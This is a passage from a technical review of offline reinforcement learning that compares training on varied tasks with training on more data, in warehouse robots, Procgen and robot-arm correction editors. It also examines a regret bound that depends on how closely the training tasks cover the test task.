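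Single-agent studies have found similar results. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained agents on recordings of Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates. More varied data improved play on new levels for every offline method, but more data alone did not. Unlike Hidaoui and colleagues, they found that cloning beat offline reinforcement learning on new levels, even when the recorded play varied in skill.

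*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had earlier used the same games and held the amount of experience fixed, although its agents learned by practice with rewards. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, spread over anything from 100 to 100,000 levels, so the average ranged from 2 million steps per level down to 2,000. Agents trained on few levels overfitted badly, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap in performance between familiar and new levels. But levels of one game are much more alike than two Atari games are, or even than a warehouse with eight robots and one with 32.

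The multi-agent results also make it hard to separate the effect of more varied training data from the effect of data closer to the test task. If the single training task has two robots and the test task has 16, adding a task with eight robots makes the data more varied but also closer to the test task. A useful control would be a model trained only on the closest task, with the same total amount of data.

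How the tasks are mixed also matters. When each batch came from a single random task instead of all of them, warehouse test scores fell by 37%. Abe and colleagues' success with separate groups of robots is consistent with this, because each of their training steps still went through every group.

### Larger networks on the same data

Hidaoui and colleagues then kept the warehouse data fixed and varied the size of the network. Scores on both training and test tasks rose steadily as the network grew from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters. Scores in the other three environments, which are easier, stopped improving at smaller sizes.

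Formanek and colleagues had found that the smallest of these widths worked best when a model trained on one task. Training on several tasks seems to make the extra capacity of a larger network useful. Kim's Atari experiments gave weak evidence of this too, but they measured predictions on familiar games, whereas the warehouse result measures performance on new tasks. A model with 6.2 million parameters is still small, and the result doesn't show how far the trend continues.

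### Task coverage and its bound

Hidaoui and colleagues also prove an upper bound on a model's regret on a new task. Regret is again the difference between the return of the best policy for the task and that of the trained policy.

Coverage means how close the training tasks come to the test task. The measure is the distance $d$ from the test task to the nearest training task $z_i$, so a smaller distance means better coverage. If $V_z^{*}$ and $V_z^{\theta}$ are the expected returns of the best policy and the trained policy in a new task $z$, the theorem is

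$$V_z^{*} - V_z^{\theta} \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2L \min_i d(z_i, z).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is an upper limit on the regret in every training task, and $L$ limits how much a policy's return can change per unit of distance between tasks. The model's regret on a new task is at most its worst regret in training plus a penalty for the distance to the nearest training task. If the model's regret is at most 3 points on every training task, $L$ is 1, and the nearest training task is 4 units away, its regret on the new task is at most 11 points.

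The penalty has a factor of 2 because the proof compares the returns of two policies between the test task and its nearest neighbour. The trained policy can earn up to $L \cdot d$ less in the test task than in the neighbour, and the best policy for the test task can earn up to $L \cdot d$ more there than in the neighbour. In the neighbour, no policy beats the trained one by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$.

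Unlike Ye and colleagues' theory of pretraining, this theorem doesn't assume that training and test tasks come from one probability distribution. It does require the tasks to share a space of states and actions and the same distribution of starting states. It also requires smoothness, which means that any policy earns similar returns in tasks that are close together. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness may fail when the structure of tasks changes abruptly.

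Their suggested distance shows how restrictive this is. It takes the largest difference between the tasks over all states and actions:

$$d(z, z') = \sup_{s,a}\left\{ |R_z - R_{z'}| + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(P_z, P_{z'}) \right\}$$

$R_z$ and $P_z$ are the reward and the next-state probabilities for state $s$ and action $a$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $D_{TV}$ runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards are at most 1. If driving forward works in one warehouse but hits a shelf in another, the distance is at least 99. With the value of $L$ from the paper's lemma, the theorem then guarantees only that the regret is below about 39,600, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 100.

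The bound's penalty also depends only on the training task nearest the target, so an identical task removes it and adding more distant tasks doesn't reduce it. Adding tasks can make the bound worse by raising $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$, as the falling training scores in the warehouse suggest. If the target is known, the theorem supports using recordings close to it. If the target isn't known, variety helps because it makes a close training task more likely.

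The true distance between tasks is impractical to calculate, so the researchers describe each task by two numbers, such as the numbers of robots and shelves, and measure distances between those. Adding a training task can't lower coverage by this measure, because it never moves the nearest task further away. The rise in coverage that the researchers call consistent with the theorem is therefore weak support for it. Comparing environments is more informative, and there coverage matches the gains in score poorly. Coverage rose steeply in foraging, which had the smallest gain, though its single-task models had also left less room for improvement.

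### Corrections for a robot arm

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, compared training on different numbers of tasks when adapting an existing policy rather than pretraining one. They froze a robot policy that had already been fine-tuned on all 130 tasks of the LIBERO benchmark and trained a small second network, the editor, to change its actions. The editor learned from demonstrations and from practice, with a reward for completing the task. The 18 held-out tasks were new only to the editor, since the policy had already been fine-tuned on them.

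For each held-out task, they ran the policy with and without the editor from the same starting positions. An episode counts as rescued if only the edited policy succeeds and as harmed if only the original succeeds. The rescue and harm rates are shares of all 1,800 pairs of episodes. The original policy succeeded in about 23% of them.

| Editor | Source tasks | Success on source tasks | Success on held-out tasks | Rescued | Harmed |
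|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the action, with a penalty for large changes | 2 | 87.0% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 21.6% |
| | 16 | 93.0% | 40.3% | 24.9% | 8.4% |
| | 112 | 94.7% | 57.6% | 40.4% | 6.2% |
| Adds a correction, with the same penalty | 2 | 92.0% | 19.7% | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| | 16 | 91.6% | 45.1% | 27.9% | 6.7% |
| | 112 | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 4.9% |
| Adds a correction within fixed limits | 2 | 93.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 22.8% |
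| | 16 | 85.6% | 23.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| | 112 | 93.6% | 50.0% | 36.8% | 10.2% |

With two source tasks, all three editors did well on those tasks and made the robot worse at the others. The third editor ruined nearly every episode in which the original policy would have succeeded. With more source tasks, every editor rescued more episodes and did less harm.

The endpoints in the table had different amounts of training, but Huang and colleagues also made a closer comparison for the third editor. Trained on two tasks with 1.53 million practice actions, it succeeded in 1% of held-out episodes. Trained on 112 tasks, it reached 44% after 1.63 million actions. That was 6% more actions in total, but about 14,500 per task instead of 765,000. Two repeat runs reached 36% and 40% after the same number of updates. This comparison comes much closer to a fixed budget than the warehouse experiment does,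 though the budgets weren't quite equal, because the 112-task editor also had 5,600 demonstrations and the two-task editor had 100.

The improvement is smaller when measured against the original policy's normal performance. The researchers made that policy replan after every five actions, although it normally executes eight. With eight, it succeeded in 41% of held-out episodes without an editor, so the 112-task editors beat it by only 7 to 17 points. When Huang and colleagues replaced the third editor's corrections with one fixed average, success fell by only 3 points, so that editor had mostly learned an adjustment that suits many tasks. The other two lost 12 and 18 points, so their corrections depended more on the situation.

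### When the extra tasks are unlike the target

Similarity to the source tasks still mattered in the robot study. Huang and colleagues tested the 16-task editors on 96 further tasks and measured how closely the camera images resembled those from the source tasks. The editor that replaces actions raised success by 34 points on the most similar third of the tasks and by 6 points on the least similar third. The editor that adds a correction with a penalty raised it by 32 and 12 points. The correlations behind these figures are modest (−0.37 and −0.33), and the editor with fixed limits showed no clear relation between similarity and improvement.

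With more source tasks, the held-out scenes also had closer matches in the source data. For an equal number of sampled images, the average distance from a held-out scene to the nearest source scene was 0.33 with two source tasks and 0.16 with 112. As in the warehouse, variety may help largely because it makes a close match more likely.

Training on a few tasks can lower success on others, even when all the tasks share a robot and a simulator. In RoboTwin, a simulator of a two-armed robot, an editor trained on four tasks raised success on them from 75% to 84% but lowered it on 12 others from 71% to 25%. Huang and colleagues didn't train an editor on more tasks there, so it is unknown whether doing so would have prevented the harm.

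Recordings of other tasks may instead hurt performance when the data already includes the target task. Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) found in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that performance fell considerably when they added recordings from related but different tasks. Network size mattered more than the choice of algorithm, which fits Hidaoui and colleagues' explanation for the falling training scores in the warehouse.

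Neither 2026 study trains models on tasks very different from the target task. The warehouse models never train on battles, and LIBERO's 130 tasks all use the same robot arm. Cherepanov, Bulichev and colleagues used more varied tasks for MARL-GPT, a single model that learns StarCraft, football and multi-agent pathfinding from offline data. Good results in all three would show that one network can learn them all, but not whether football recordings improve play in StarCraft. Testing that requires a comparison with a model trained on StarCraft alone.
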